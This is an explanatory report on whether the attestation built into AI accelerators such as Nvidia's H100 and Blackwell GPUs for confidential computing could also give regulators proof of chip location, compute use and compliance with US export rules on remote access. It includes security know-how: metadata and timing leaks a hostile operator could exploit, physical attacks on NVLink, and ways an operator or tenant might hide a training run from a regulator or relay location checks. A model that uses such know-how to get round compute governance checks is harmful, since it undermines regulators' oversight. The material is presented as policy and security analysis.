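# Confidential computing and governance attestation on the same AI accelerator

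## Who needs to hide what, and who needs proof of what?

Confidential computing lets someone run software on another party's machine without the machine's owner being able to read the data or alter the code. Encryption has long protected data stored on disks and sent across networks, but processors normally work on unencrypted data, which whoever controls the machine can read from its memory. Chip makers addressed this first in ordinary server processors and later in accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, including Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. A chip with this feature can also sign a report on its own state, so that a remote customer can check that the protection is on.

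Governments and treaty designers are interested in the signature. A chip that can prove its protection is on might also prove where it is, how much computing it did or which rules its software followed. Governance attestation is proof of this kind given to a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner. Confidential computing and governance attestation could both use the same secret inside the chip and the same certificates from its manufacturer, together known as the attestation root. But a regulator is also an outsider, and customers pay for confidential computing to keep outsiders away from their work.

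### A data centre and its parties

Suppose a company, the operator, runs a data centre with 2,000 H100-class GPUs. It rents 800 to one tenant, an AI company, and 200 to another, a hospital group. The operator keeps the other 1,000, which it may use, rent out later or leave idle. A regulator in another country wants proof, for example, that all 2,000 GPUs are where the operator declared them to be and that nobody used them for a training run above an agreed size. The chip manufacturer has no staff in the building, but every proof depends on keys that it certified.

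The AI company wants to hide its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training code and its customers' prompts. The hospital group wants to hide patient records. Before they upload anything, both want proof that the machines are genuine, that the protection is on and that the machines are running the software they sent. They mainly distrust the operator, because the provider of an ordinary cloud can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Tenants that share hardware also have some reason to distrust each other, since one may learn about another's work through a side channel, an indirect signal such as timing or power draw.

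The operator has secrets of its own, such as who its customers are, how busy the site is and how it guards the building. It wants to prove to tenants that it cannot see their work, because some will not rent otherwise, and to the regulator that the site follows the rules. It also has reason to distrust both. A tenant may break the rules without the operator noticing, because the operator cannot see into the tenant's memory, and an inspector may learn more than the inspection requires. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, treats this second risk as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors who visit a military base to look at nuclear weapons also learn about the host's weak points, and even the location of chips becomes sensitive once an army depends on them.

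The regulator wants proof of the agreed facts. It distrusts the operator, the tenants, or both acting together, and it may distrust a manufacturer based in a rival country. It also needs to hide its tests, which lose their value once the tested company knows them, and how much it already knows. Harack and colleagues warn that an exchange of information could show the inspected state how much the other side had found out.

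The manufacturer must keep its chip designs and, above all, its signing keys secret, and it needs everyone else to accept its signature. It has to be wary of whoever holds the chips, because an owner who extracted a chip's key could forge that chip's reports.

### How a machine proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the part of a machine that hides a tenant's work. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, defines a TEE as providing some level of assurance for each of three properties: outsiders cannot view data in use, change that data, or change the running code. Outsiders include the machine's own operating system, its administrators and the owner of the infrastructure.

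In the usual design, the processor encrypts memory with a key that no software can reach. It decrypts data entering the chip and encrypts it again before writing it back to memory. The operator's software still decides which virtual machine runs and when, but anyone who reads the memory through that software gets ciphertext. A virtual machine with this protection is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Tenants can run existing programs in a CVM without rewriting them, which is a large part of its commercial appeal.

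These protections don't help a tenant who cannot tell whether they are on. Bursell, the consortium's executive director, explains in his talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* why the tenant can't simply ask. If he asks someone he doesn't trust to run a program inside a TEE, he has no reason to believe them when they say they have done it, so the evidence has to come from the chip.

It starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash: a short string that the hardware computes from firmware, software or settings, and that comes out different if a single bit changes. An attestation report is a set of measurements with a signature from a key that belongs to the chip. For the hospital group, the exchange would follow the pattern that the consortium gives, with a final step that ANSSI considers essential:

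1. The hospital group's checking software connects to the rented machine and sends a fresh random number, known as a nonce.
2. Trusted hardware in the machine gathers the measurements, along with details such as the chip's model and firmware version.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce together and returns the report.
4. The checking software tests the signature and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer.
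5. It compares the measurements with the values it expects, and looks for its own nonce, which rules out an old report that someone recorded earlier.
6. If everything matches, the hospital group releases the key that decrypts the patient records, over a channel that ends inside the TEE.

The certificates matter because a signature alone shows only that some key was used to sign. A certificate is a signed statement about who or what a key belongs to. The manufacturer certifies the chip's key, often through one or two intermediate certificates, and the chain ends at a public key that the manufacturer publishes. But Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever can certify a key can produce valid reports for any measurements, without having a chip.

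A hash also identifies a program without showing that the program is any good. ANSSI points out that the hardware hashes only what the host loads at the start, so memory that the host adds later does not appear in the report. Each program therefore has to check the next one before launching it, up to the application. ANSSI found no cloud provider in 2025 that let customers audit this whole sequence for a CVM.

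### Who checks, and who acts on the check

The standard vocabulary for such exchanges comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. It separates three roles. The attester, here the rented machine with its GPUs, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, as the hospital group does when it releases its key. All three usually depend on the manufacturer, which vouches for the attester's signing key and often supplies the reference values, the list of measurements that count as good.

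One organisation can hold several roles. A hospital group with its own security staff might run the verifier itself, while a smaller one would pay a service to do it. Evidence can also take two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence first and forwards it to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues note that the same device may have to produce evidence for different relying parties and may use both routes at once, so the architecture allows one GPU to produce evidence for both a hospital and a regulator.

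The separation of verifier from relying party matters a good deal for privacy. Evidence can be detailed, and Birkholz and colleagues caution that it may expose much about a device's internal state and potentially about its users. The verifier's result can be as thin as a yes or a no. A regulator that receives only the result learns far less than one that runs the verifier. It also has to trust whoever does run it. (Harack and colleagues use "Verifier" for a state that checks another state's compliance, and "Prover" for the state under inspection. In the terms of RFC 9334 the checking state is a relying party, which may or may not run its own verifier.)

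### The same check with different suspects

Gloria Z argues that an auditor could follow the same steps as a user's software does today: request a report, check it, and review the code it identifies. That seems right mechanically, but an auditor's circumstances differ from a user's.

In confidential computing, the tenant asks for the proof because it doesn't trust the operator. The hospital group chose the software, so it knows which hash to expect. If the report is wrong, it withholds its decryption key and loses little but time. The regulator wrote none of the software on the 1,000 rented GPUs. It can use a hash to confirm that a particular program is running, but somebody still has to show what that program does, which may mean disclosing source code that the AI company wants to hide. The regulator also has no key it can withhold to stop the work, unless a licensing scheme gives it one.

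There are also more parties to suspect. The AI company might train a forbidden model without the operator's knowledge, the operator might train one on the 1,000 GPUs it kept, or the two might work together. A TEE protects the workload equally well in each case. The encryption that keeps the operator from reading the hospital group's records also keeps it from seeing what the AI company is doing, so even an honest operator can tell a regulator less than it could in an ordinary cloud.

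The two kinds of proof also differ in scope. A tenant needs proof about the machines it rents, while the regulator needs proof that no training run on any of the 2,000 GPUs exceeded the agreed size. Harack and colleagues stress that negative claims like this are much harder to prove. A state can show that it has an AI capability by using it, but to show that it lacks one it may have to hand over a great deal of evidence. Gloria Z divides the task into checking that declarations of work are accurate, that the work follows the rules, and that the declarations are complete, with no chips or computing left out. The hospital group doesn't need completeness for its own purposes, but the regulator does. The regulator has no interest in the group's 200 GPUs in themselves, but it cannot ignore them because someone could hide a training run under a hospital's name.

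Finally, the regulator may face a stronger adversary. The consortium aims to make it unprofitable or impractical for an operator to break into a TEE, but concedes that nation states may judge differently whether an attack is worthwhile. It expects TEEs to withstand simple physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between processor and memory. ANSSI, however, reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise, and it advises customers not to rely on confidential computing if the provider may be hostile. A hospital group that mostly fears a curious administrator can accept these limits, but a regulator must consider an operator that has the chips in its own building and perhaps a government's backing.

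### What each party may learn

For the example, a fair division of knowledge would look like this.

| Party | May learn | May not learn |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | The state of its own 800 GPUs; which facts about them reach the regulator | Anything about the hospital group's work; the content of the regulator's tests |
| Hospital group | The state of its own 200 GPUs; which facts about them reach the regulator | Anything about the AI company's work |
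| Operator | Who rents which GPUs and for how long; power draw and volume of network traffic; whether the site passed | Tenants' code, data, weights, prompts and results |
| Manufacturer | Which chips it made and certified; their firmware versions, if it runs the verifier | What any tenant runs |
| Regulator | The agreed facts, and that genuine chips support them | Patient records, weights and code; any detail from which it could work these out |

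The operator's row includes things it unavoidably knows, because it sends the invoices and pays for the electricity. For the operator, learning nothing must therefore mean that the governance report adds no knowledge of a workload to what it gets from running the building. The regulator may learn only the agreed fact and whatever follows from it. Even a report with no readable content can exceed that limit because, as the consortium notes, a chip's unique key lets an observer follow that chip's activity.

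Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a party keeps its work perfectly private and can still show that all of its computations followed the rules. They expect no real system to be perfect, and they expect any new on-chip mechanism to take several years to cover a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. That delay is the practical reason for trying the attestation root that accelerators already have. Can one root give the tenant and the regulator the proof each needs, while the regulator and the operator learn nothing about a workload beyond the agreed fact?

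## How does a GPU hide a tenant's work from the operator and prove that it does?

Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing, so its design is the obvious candidate for a shared attestation root. Nvidia publishes overviews but keeps most of the firmware closed. Much of what outsiders know about the details comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, recorded the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and compared it with Nvidia's patents.

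A GPU cannot protect a tenant on its own, because programs start on the machine's main processor, the CPU, which prepares the data and hands work to the GPU. A tenant, such as a hospital group renting a single H100 to analyse patient records, therefore first needs a CVM on the CPU, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU then joins that CVM.

### From reset to the first computation

The operator moves first. Its hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines, puts the GPU into one of three modes, which Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes:

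- In CC-Off, the chip works as an ordinary GPU.
- In CC-On, every protection is active.
- In CC-DevTools, the encryption stays on, but programmers can use the measuring tools that help them find bottlenecks.

A mode change takes effect only when the GPU resets. During the reset, the chip locks its memory until the firmware has wiped it, so none of the previous tenant's data remains. The firmware also sets up a firewall that blocks the host machine from most of the chip's control registers and from a large protected region of its memory.

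The hospital group has no part in any of this, so it relies on the chip's report to learn which mode is on.

Next, the operator starts the CVM, and the Nvidia driver inside it contacts the GPU. The two perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret over a line that others can listen to. They then use that secret to derive separate keys for different jobs. Gu and colleagues list 44 such keys on an H100, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out.

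The CPU shields the CVM's memory from all devices, including the GPU, so data has to take a detour. It passes through a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the CVM, the GPU and the operator can all read. A batch of patient records would travel like this:

1. The driver encrypts the records inside the CVM with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces a tag, a short check value that depends on the key and the ciphertext.
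2. It places the ciphertext and the tag in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches both and recomputes the tag. If the two tags differ, someone has altered the data and the transfer fails.
4. If they match, the engine decrypts the records into the protected region, where the GPU works on them at full speed.

Results return the same way. Each message uses a new counter value, so the same record sent twice produces different ciphertext. The receiver keeps its own count, so an old message that the operator recorded and sent again will fail the check.

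The records are not encrypted inside the H100's own memory. Nertney explains that this memory sits in the same package as the processor, where common probing tools can't reach it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe GPU memory as encrypted in Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. But they tested speed and assumed the security rather than testing it, so their description is weak evidence that the design changed.

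### The keys behind the signature

Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture. According to Nertney, the company destroys all other copies of the private key and keeps only the matching public key.

The GPU does not sign its reports with this key. At each full reset it computes a second key, the attestation key, by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore yields a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and four more certificates connect the identity key to Nvidia, which makes five in all:

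| Certificate | Vouches for | Where the checking software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | The key fused into this one chip | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certified the chip | The Nvidia driver |
| Model | The authority for this model of GPU | The Nvidia driver |
| Root | Nvidia itself | The driver, but replaced by a local copy |

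The local copy of the root matters because a tampered driver could supply a false one, as Gu and colleagues point out.

Nothing in this chain refers to a tenant, so a regulator that trusted Nvidia's root could use the same five certificates to confirm that a genuine H100 had signed a report. To that extent, the root can already serve both confidential computing and governance attestation, but the chain does not determine what the chip puts into the report.

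### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia runs its own verifier, the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nertney sets out the exchange in 30 steps, which come down to these:

1. Nvidia's attestation software generates a random nonce of at least 128 bits and passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU puts the nonce into a report with its measurements and signs the report with its attestation key.
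3. The software sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to NRAS over an encrypted connection.
4. NRAS follows the certificates to Nvidia's root, asks a revocation service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of them, and checks the signature. It also remembers the nonce for 24 hours so that it can reject a repeat.
5. NRAS fetches Nvidia's signed list of reference values for that GPU model and driver version, and compares the measurements with it.
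6. NRAS returns a signed token that contains the result and an expiry time.
7. The hospital group's software checks the token, applies any rules of its own and switches the GPU to its ready state. Only then can the GPU run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

A tenant whose machines have no outside connection can run the check locally, at the risk of relying on an old revocation list.

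That was the arrangement in 2023, when the service checked the GPU. By July 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* described NRAS as checking the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. Once the check succeeds, the tenant sends its decryption keys into the CVM.

Nvidia adds that the exchange typically happens once, at startup. One check is enough for the hospital group because the operator cannot change the mode without a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the session keys. A report that the chip signed in January is much less useful to a regulator who wants to know what the chip did between January and June.

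### What the two reports contain

The GPU's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Another block identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware from which the GPU starts. Hashing the chip's entire state would be impractical, so Nvidia selected the registers that show whether CC-On took effect. The report also shows whether the chip is in CC-DevTools, so a tenant can refuse a GPU whose measuring tools are open. Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware that runs on the GPU, so the reference values also come from Nvidia.

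The CPU's report comes from Intel or AMD hardware and has its own certificate chain. It contains a hash of the software that the host loaded when the CVM started, which is the hospital group's machine image. If later parts of the image load separately, the hash covers only the first part, a gap that ANSSI identified.

Neither report identifies the programs that later run on the GPU. The GPU signs its report before it receives any tenant program, and Gu and colleagues don't describe any record in the report reserved for one. CUDA programs arrive afterwards through the bounce buffer, encrypted like the patient records. The CPU's hash also dates from launch. If the image contains an ordinary Linux system with the usual AI tools, its hash is the same whether the tenant later trains a model, answers customers' questions or leaves the machine idle.

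A tenant can close part of this gap. It could build an image that runs only one fixed program, so that the image's hash indirectly determines what the GPU will run. Or the image could hash each program before launching it and send the hashes to a verifier. Both methods need the tenant's cooperation, and neither records the model weights and training data that arrive later unless the image is built to do so.

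If the regulator received the existing reports from all 1,000 rented GPUs, it would learn that genuine Nvidia chips signed them, which firmware and driver versions the chips had, and whether confidential computing was on. It would learn nothing about the size of any training run.

### What CC-On closes, and what still leaks

An operator normally has several ways to watch a GPU at work. Performance counters record how heavily a program uses each part of the chip. A debug port called JTAG gives engineers access to the electronics. The management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, lets technicians remotely read temperatures and the counters, and update firmware.

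CC-On disables the counters and the debug port. It also blocks every management path that could reach tenant data and limits the remaining paths to what Nertney calls an "anonymous 'card health' only level of detail". The tenant loses some visibility too. Asad and Grunseid found that GPU profiling did not work even from inside the CVM, and that fine-grained timers gave unusable readings.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a hostile operator and reading all 4.2 million register positions that an H100 exposes to its host. The share that returned a nonzero value fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. They could not tell what those 1,042 positions hold, because Nvidia doesn't document them, and they urged the company to explain why the positions remain readable.

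The researchers also examined six routes by which data passes between the CVM and the GPU. On the main command route, the contents were encrypted but much of the accompanying metadata was not. An operator who reads the bounce buffer can therefore follow the progress of commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some by changing the metadata. In 4,394 logged transfers, those of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than small ones, which would let an observer estimate sizes. The researchers could not establish how fully the route carrying the tenant's own programs and data is protected, because Nvidia's CUDA software is closed. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

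The confirmed leaks expose the timing of the work, not the patient records. They still matter in the hospital example, where a governance report must add nothing to what the operator already knows, because they give the operator somewhat more information than it can get from its electricity meter.

The counters that Nvidia turns off would be a natural way for a regulator to measure how much computing a chip did, but an observer could also use them to infer what the chip is doing, which is why Nvidia disables them. A regulator who wants this measurement would be asking Nvidia to reopen a side channel or build a new counter that reveals less.

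### Which attacks the design is meant to stop

Nertney divides attacks into those that the H100 should resist and those for which Nvidia makes no promise.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks, for example by the operator's hypervisor | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks, such as a recording device on the connection between CPU and GPU | Denial of service, such as cutting the power or the network |
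| Returning the machine to older software | |
| Attacks on the cryptography | |
| Replaying old data or returning it to an earlier state | |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) keeps the same division for Blackwell. Denial of service would inconvenience the hospital group but not expose its data, because the keys disappear when the GPU resets. Sophisticated physical attacks are more serious. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its memory. This is difficult and likely to ruin the chip, but an operator who owns 2,000 chips can afford to ruin a few.

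The CPU may be an easier target than the GPU. The CVM holds all the tenant's data before the GPU receives it and fully controls the GPU's configuration, so anyone who breaks into the CVM doesn't need to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of published flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX, which the makers have to fix with firmware updates. A verifier therefore has to check the CPU's firmware version as carefully as the GPU's.

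### From one GPU to eight, and beyond

Few large AI models fit on one GPU. Published descriptions differ on whether confidential computing covers work spread over several GPUs, mainly because support has changed with each generation of chips and with driver releases in between.

The early H100 software protected only one GPU per CVM. Nvidia later introduced Protected PCIe, a mode that places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches connecting them in one CVM, and attests the switches as well as the GPUs. Nvidia left the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted because encrypting it would have been too slow. According to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, the mode works only when one virtual machine takes all eight GPUs of an air-cooled machine.

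That traffic runs over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed connection. A user asked in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, whether a physical attacker could compromise it. The reply was yes, with the caveat that equipment for reading a proprietary connection may be hard to get.

Blackwell has encryption hardware in the links. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described how this allows up to eight GPUs in one CVM, with NVLink encrypted. Customers had to wait for software support. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not see NVLink in a confidential machine with eight GPUs learned that support would come in a future release. A later post confirmed that eight-GPU systems worked with driver version 590. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published measurements from eight B200 GPUs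 with the encryption running.

Within a single machine, Blackwell protects work on up to eight GPUs, including the traffic between them. The H100 and H200 protect work on eight GPUs only if the operator does not tap or tamper with the NVLink connections.

Work spread over several machines is harder. Network cards can normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing blocks this. Data must instead go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU and then to the other GPU, using the slow bounce buffers at each end. They did not measure how much this slows the work. In the example, the AI company's 800 GPUs would form 100 protected islands of eight. A training run across all of them would exchange data between islands constantly, so the slowdown could be large. The regulator would have 100 CPU reports and 800 GPU reports but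 could not tell from them whether the islands were working on the same model.

A newer standard, TDISP, should remove the bounce buffers by letting a trusted device read a CVM's memory directly over an encrypted connection. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues found in the notes for driver 590 that neither the H100's generation nor Blackwell used it yet, and Asad and Grunseid still described it as a future option.

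Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will protect a whole NVL72 rack at close to unencrypted speed. This is a marketing claim rather than a measurement. If it is true, each island would grow from eight GPUs to 72, and the AI company would need about a dozen islands.

### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's calculations, since the GPU works on unencrypted data in its own memory. The delays come from moving data and instructions in and out of the GPU. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai measured these delays by running the same jobs on the same machine with the protection on and off.

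Researchers found that encryption slows GPU work in two main ways. Each time the CPU sends a GPU an instruction to start a piece of work, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. A language model may need around 180 such instructions for each step of its answer, and in a synthetic test this made the GPU 2.4 times slower. When the software bundled the whole step into a single instruction, the slowdown shrank to 4%. Encryption also reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10% to 18%, which bundling doesn't improve.

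| Work | Model | Hardware | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, standard software | Qwen3-8B | One B200 | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | Typically about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Long answers (2,048 tokens), tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
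| Short answers (256 tokens), tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, various loads | Qwen3.5-397B | HGX B300 | 1.0–7.5% less output | Nvidia |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | Unnamed, 41 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 13% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | The same model | Eight B200s | 24% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |
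| Training a mixture-of-experts model | Unnamed, about 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | 11% more time per step | Asad and Grunseid |

(A token is a word or part of a word. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.)

Both sources summarise their results favourably. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own table goes down to 92.5%. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% to 13% slowdown for training, which leaves out the 8-bit run. The two sets of measurements still agree reasonably well on answering requests, and many tenants would accept the slowdown of a few per cent there. Training slows more, and the regulator in the example cares about training. An AI company that doesn't fear its operator would have little reason to accept a 13% slowdown just to produce reports for a regulator.

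### Other makers

Confidential computing for other accelerators appears mostly in research so far. Gu and colleagues cite work on intelligence processing units and neural processing units, where researchers had more freedom to change the hardware than with a finished GPU. Intel and AMD, which supply the CPU half of Nvidia's system, have designed extensions (TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, respectively) that use TDISP to admit outside devices into a CVM. Because TDISP is a shared standard, another maker's accelerator could join a CVM in the same way. It would still sign its reports with its maker's keys, so a regulator overseeing a data centre with accelerators from several makers would have to trust a separate root of trust for each.

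## What do governments want to know about AI chips, and which of it can a chip attest?

The certificates behind an H100's report would let a regulator confirm that the chip is genuine, just as a tenant does. Regulators want to know a good deal more than that. The facts they seek are of six kinds:

1. which chips there are, and where
2. which firmware and settings the chips use
3. how much computing the chips have done
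4. what kind of work it was, above all whether it trained a model or ran a finished one, which is called inference
5. what a model can do, or which safeguards restrict it
6. who the tenant is

A chip can measure some of these facts itself, for example by hashing its firmware. For others it can only supply clues from which someone has to infer the answer. The rest are recorded outside the chip, in contracts and company registers. A US rule of November 2026 depends on all three kinds of fact.

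### A rule about rented chips

The US government wants to close a gap in its export controls with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Before this rule, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Department of Commerce. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

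The rule adds a section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre when three conditions hold:

- The data centre is outside the United States.
- It gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". A covered company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
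- The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability that it is so.

TPP stands for total processing performance, BIS's measure of how powerful a chip is. It is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 990 times 16, or 15,800. The National Law Review uses 15,832, which puts the threshold at 758 H100s. The threshold is 334 GPUs for Nvidia's newer B200, and four GB300 NVL72 racks are enough to reach it.

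BIS adds up the TPP to which covered companies have access, so the size of the whole site doesn't matter. Suppose that the data centre with 2,000 H100s is outside the United States, and round each GPU to 16,000 TPP. The result then depends on who rents what:

| Situation | GPUs that count | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company has a Chinese parent and rents 800 GPUs | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
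| It has a Chinese parent and rents 700 | 700 | 11.2 million | No |
| It rents 700, the hospital group rents 200, and both have Chinese parents | 900 | 14.4 million | Yes |
| It has a Chinese parent and rents 400 GPUs here and 400 at a linked site | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| It has no covered parent but trains a model on 800 GPUs for a company that does | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| It has no covered parent or customer and rents 800 | 0 | 0 | No |

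The case with two tenants follows from the calculation, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a sum over all the covered companies that a data centre serves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres are sites on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole; a purely digital link is enough. The case of the model trained for somebody else comes from the rule's preamble. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS there extends the requirement to customers who train models for a covered company or provide models to one.

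Attestation could help prove the number of GPUs. If 800 GPUs each sign a fresh nonce with a different certified key, at least 800 genuine H100s exist, and their TPP follows from the model name. Proving that a tenant stays below the threshold is harder, because 700 signatures do not rule out another 100 GPUs that nobody asked to sign. Attestation is also of little use for showing whether sites are linked. A GPU's report could list the other GPUs in its machine, but whether two buildings share workloads depends on network equipment and scheduling software outside the machine.

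The chips cannot show where the tenant's parent company has its headquarters. If a Chinese company bought the tenant, the GPUs, firmware and programs would stay the same, and so would every attestation report. But the operator would probably need a licence to keep serving the tenant, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a restricted use as a new transfer of the chips, even if they stay where they are.

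BIS relies on paperwork for this part. Before a sale, the seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's own "know your customer" checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls one of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who holds the hardware, including an operator who had no part in importing it. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

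An older control, section 744.23, depends on a company's share of a data centre's computing capacity instead of a total. BIS now reads it as covering any data centre where a covered company is the main remote user, with more than half of the capacity, and says it has meant this since 2023. The AI company's 800 GPUs are 40% of the site, so this control would not apply to them. It would apply to a covered company that rented 60 GPUs in a data centre of 100, even though 60 H100s come to less than a million TPP. To apply this test, a regulator needs to know the total number of chips on the site, including those that no covered company uses.

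The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that BIS supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power to regulate such services. Congress has not passed the bill. A court could therefore find that BIS lacks the authority for parts of the rule, though that would not change which of the relevant facts a chip can prove.

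### Finding a chip by the speed of its answer

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. (Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates.) Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), these reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They record where a supplier sent its chips, but not whether someone later moved them to another country.

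A chip cannot measure its own position. It has no satellite receiver, and one would hardly work inside a steel rack anyway. But it can sign an answer, and someone else can time how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby. The check works like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the GPU a fresh random number and starts a clock.
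2. The GPU signs the number with its own key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature and follows the certificates to the manufacturer.
4. It multiplies the time by the speed of the signal and divides by two, because the signal went there and back. The chip cannot be farther away than the result.

Suppose the 2,000 GPUs are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the regulator has a server in Singapore. The server sends a request to one GPU and receives the answer 4 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so the GPU is at most 600 km away. Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 km per millisecond, which would lower the limit to 400 km, but a careful regulator would use 600 km because radio links are almost as fast as light in a vacuum. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore.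 A round trip would take more than 13 milliseconds by any route, so the GPU that answered is not in China.

An operator or a congested network can delay an answer in this check and make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nobody can make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's key. A relay in Johor could pass the random number on to a smuggled GPU in China, but the relay has no key and would have to wait for the GPU's reply. A fast answer is therefore good evidence about location. A regulator who treated every slow answer as smuggling would accuse many honest operators, because a slow answer may mean only that the connection was poor.

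The check is also coarse. A radius of 600 km around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the regulator would learn that the GPU is not in China, but not which country it is in. A more precise location requires a closer server and a faster reply. At the speed of light in fibre, each millisecond the GPU spends producing its signature adds 100 km to the radius. A cryptographic technique called distance bounding keeps the signing time out of the measurement. The server and the chip agree on a secret beforehand, the chip answers the timed question with a very short calculation that uses the secret, and it signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

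Checking a chip's location doesn't require information about its workload. The server sends a random number and receives a signature over it, and the exchange looks the same whether the GPU is training a model, analysing patient records or idle. The regulator doesn't need the measurements in the H100's standard report to establish location, and the chip's maker could design a shorter reply without them. The regulator does have to trust the server's operator to report the response time and the server's position accurately, because the chip signs only the random number.

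### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers in May 2025. Starting 180 days after becoming law, it would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to another user or had been the target of tampering. The Department of Commerce would study whether to require further mechanisms later.

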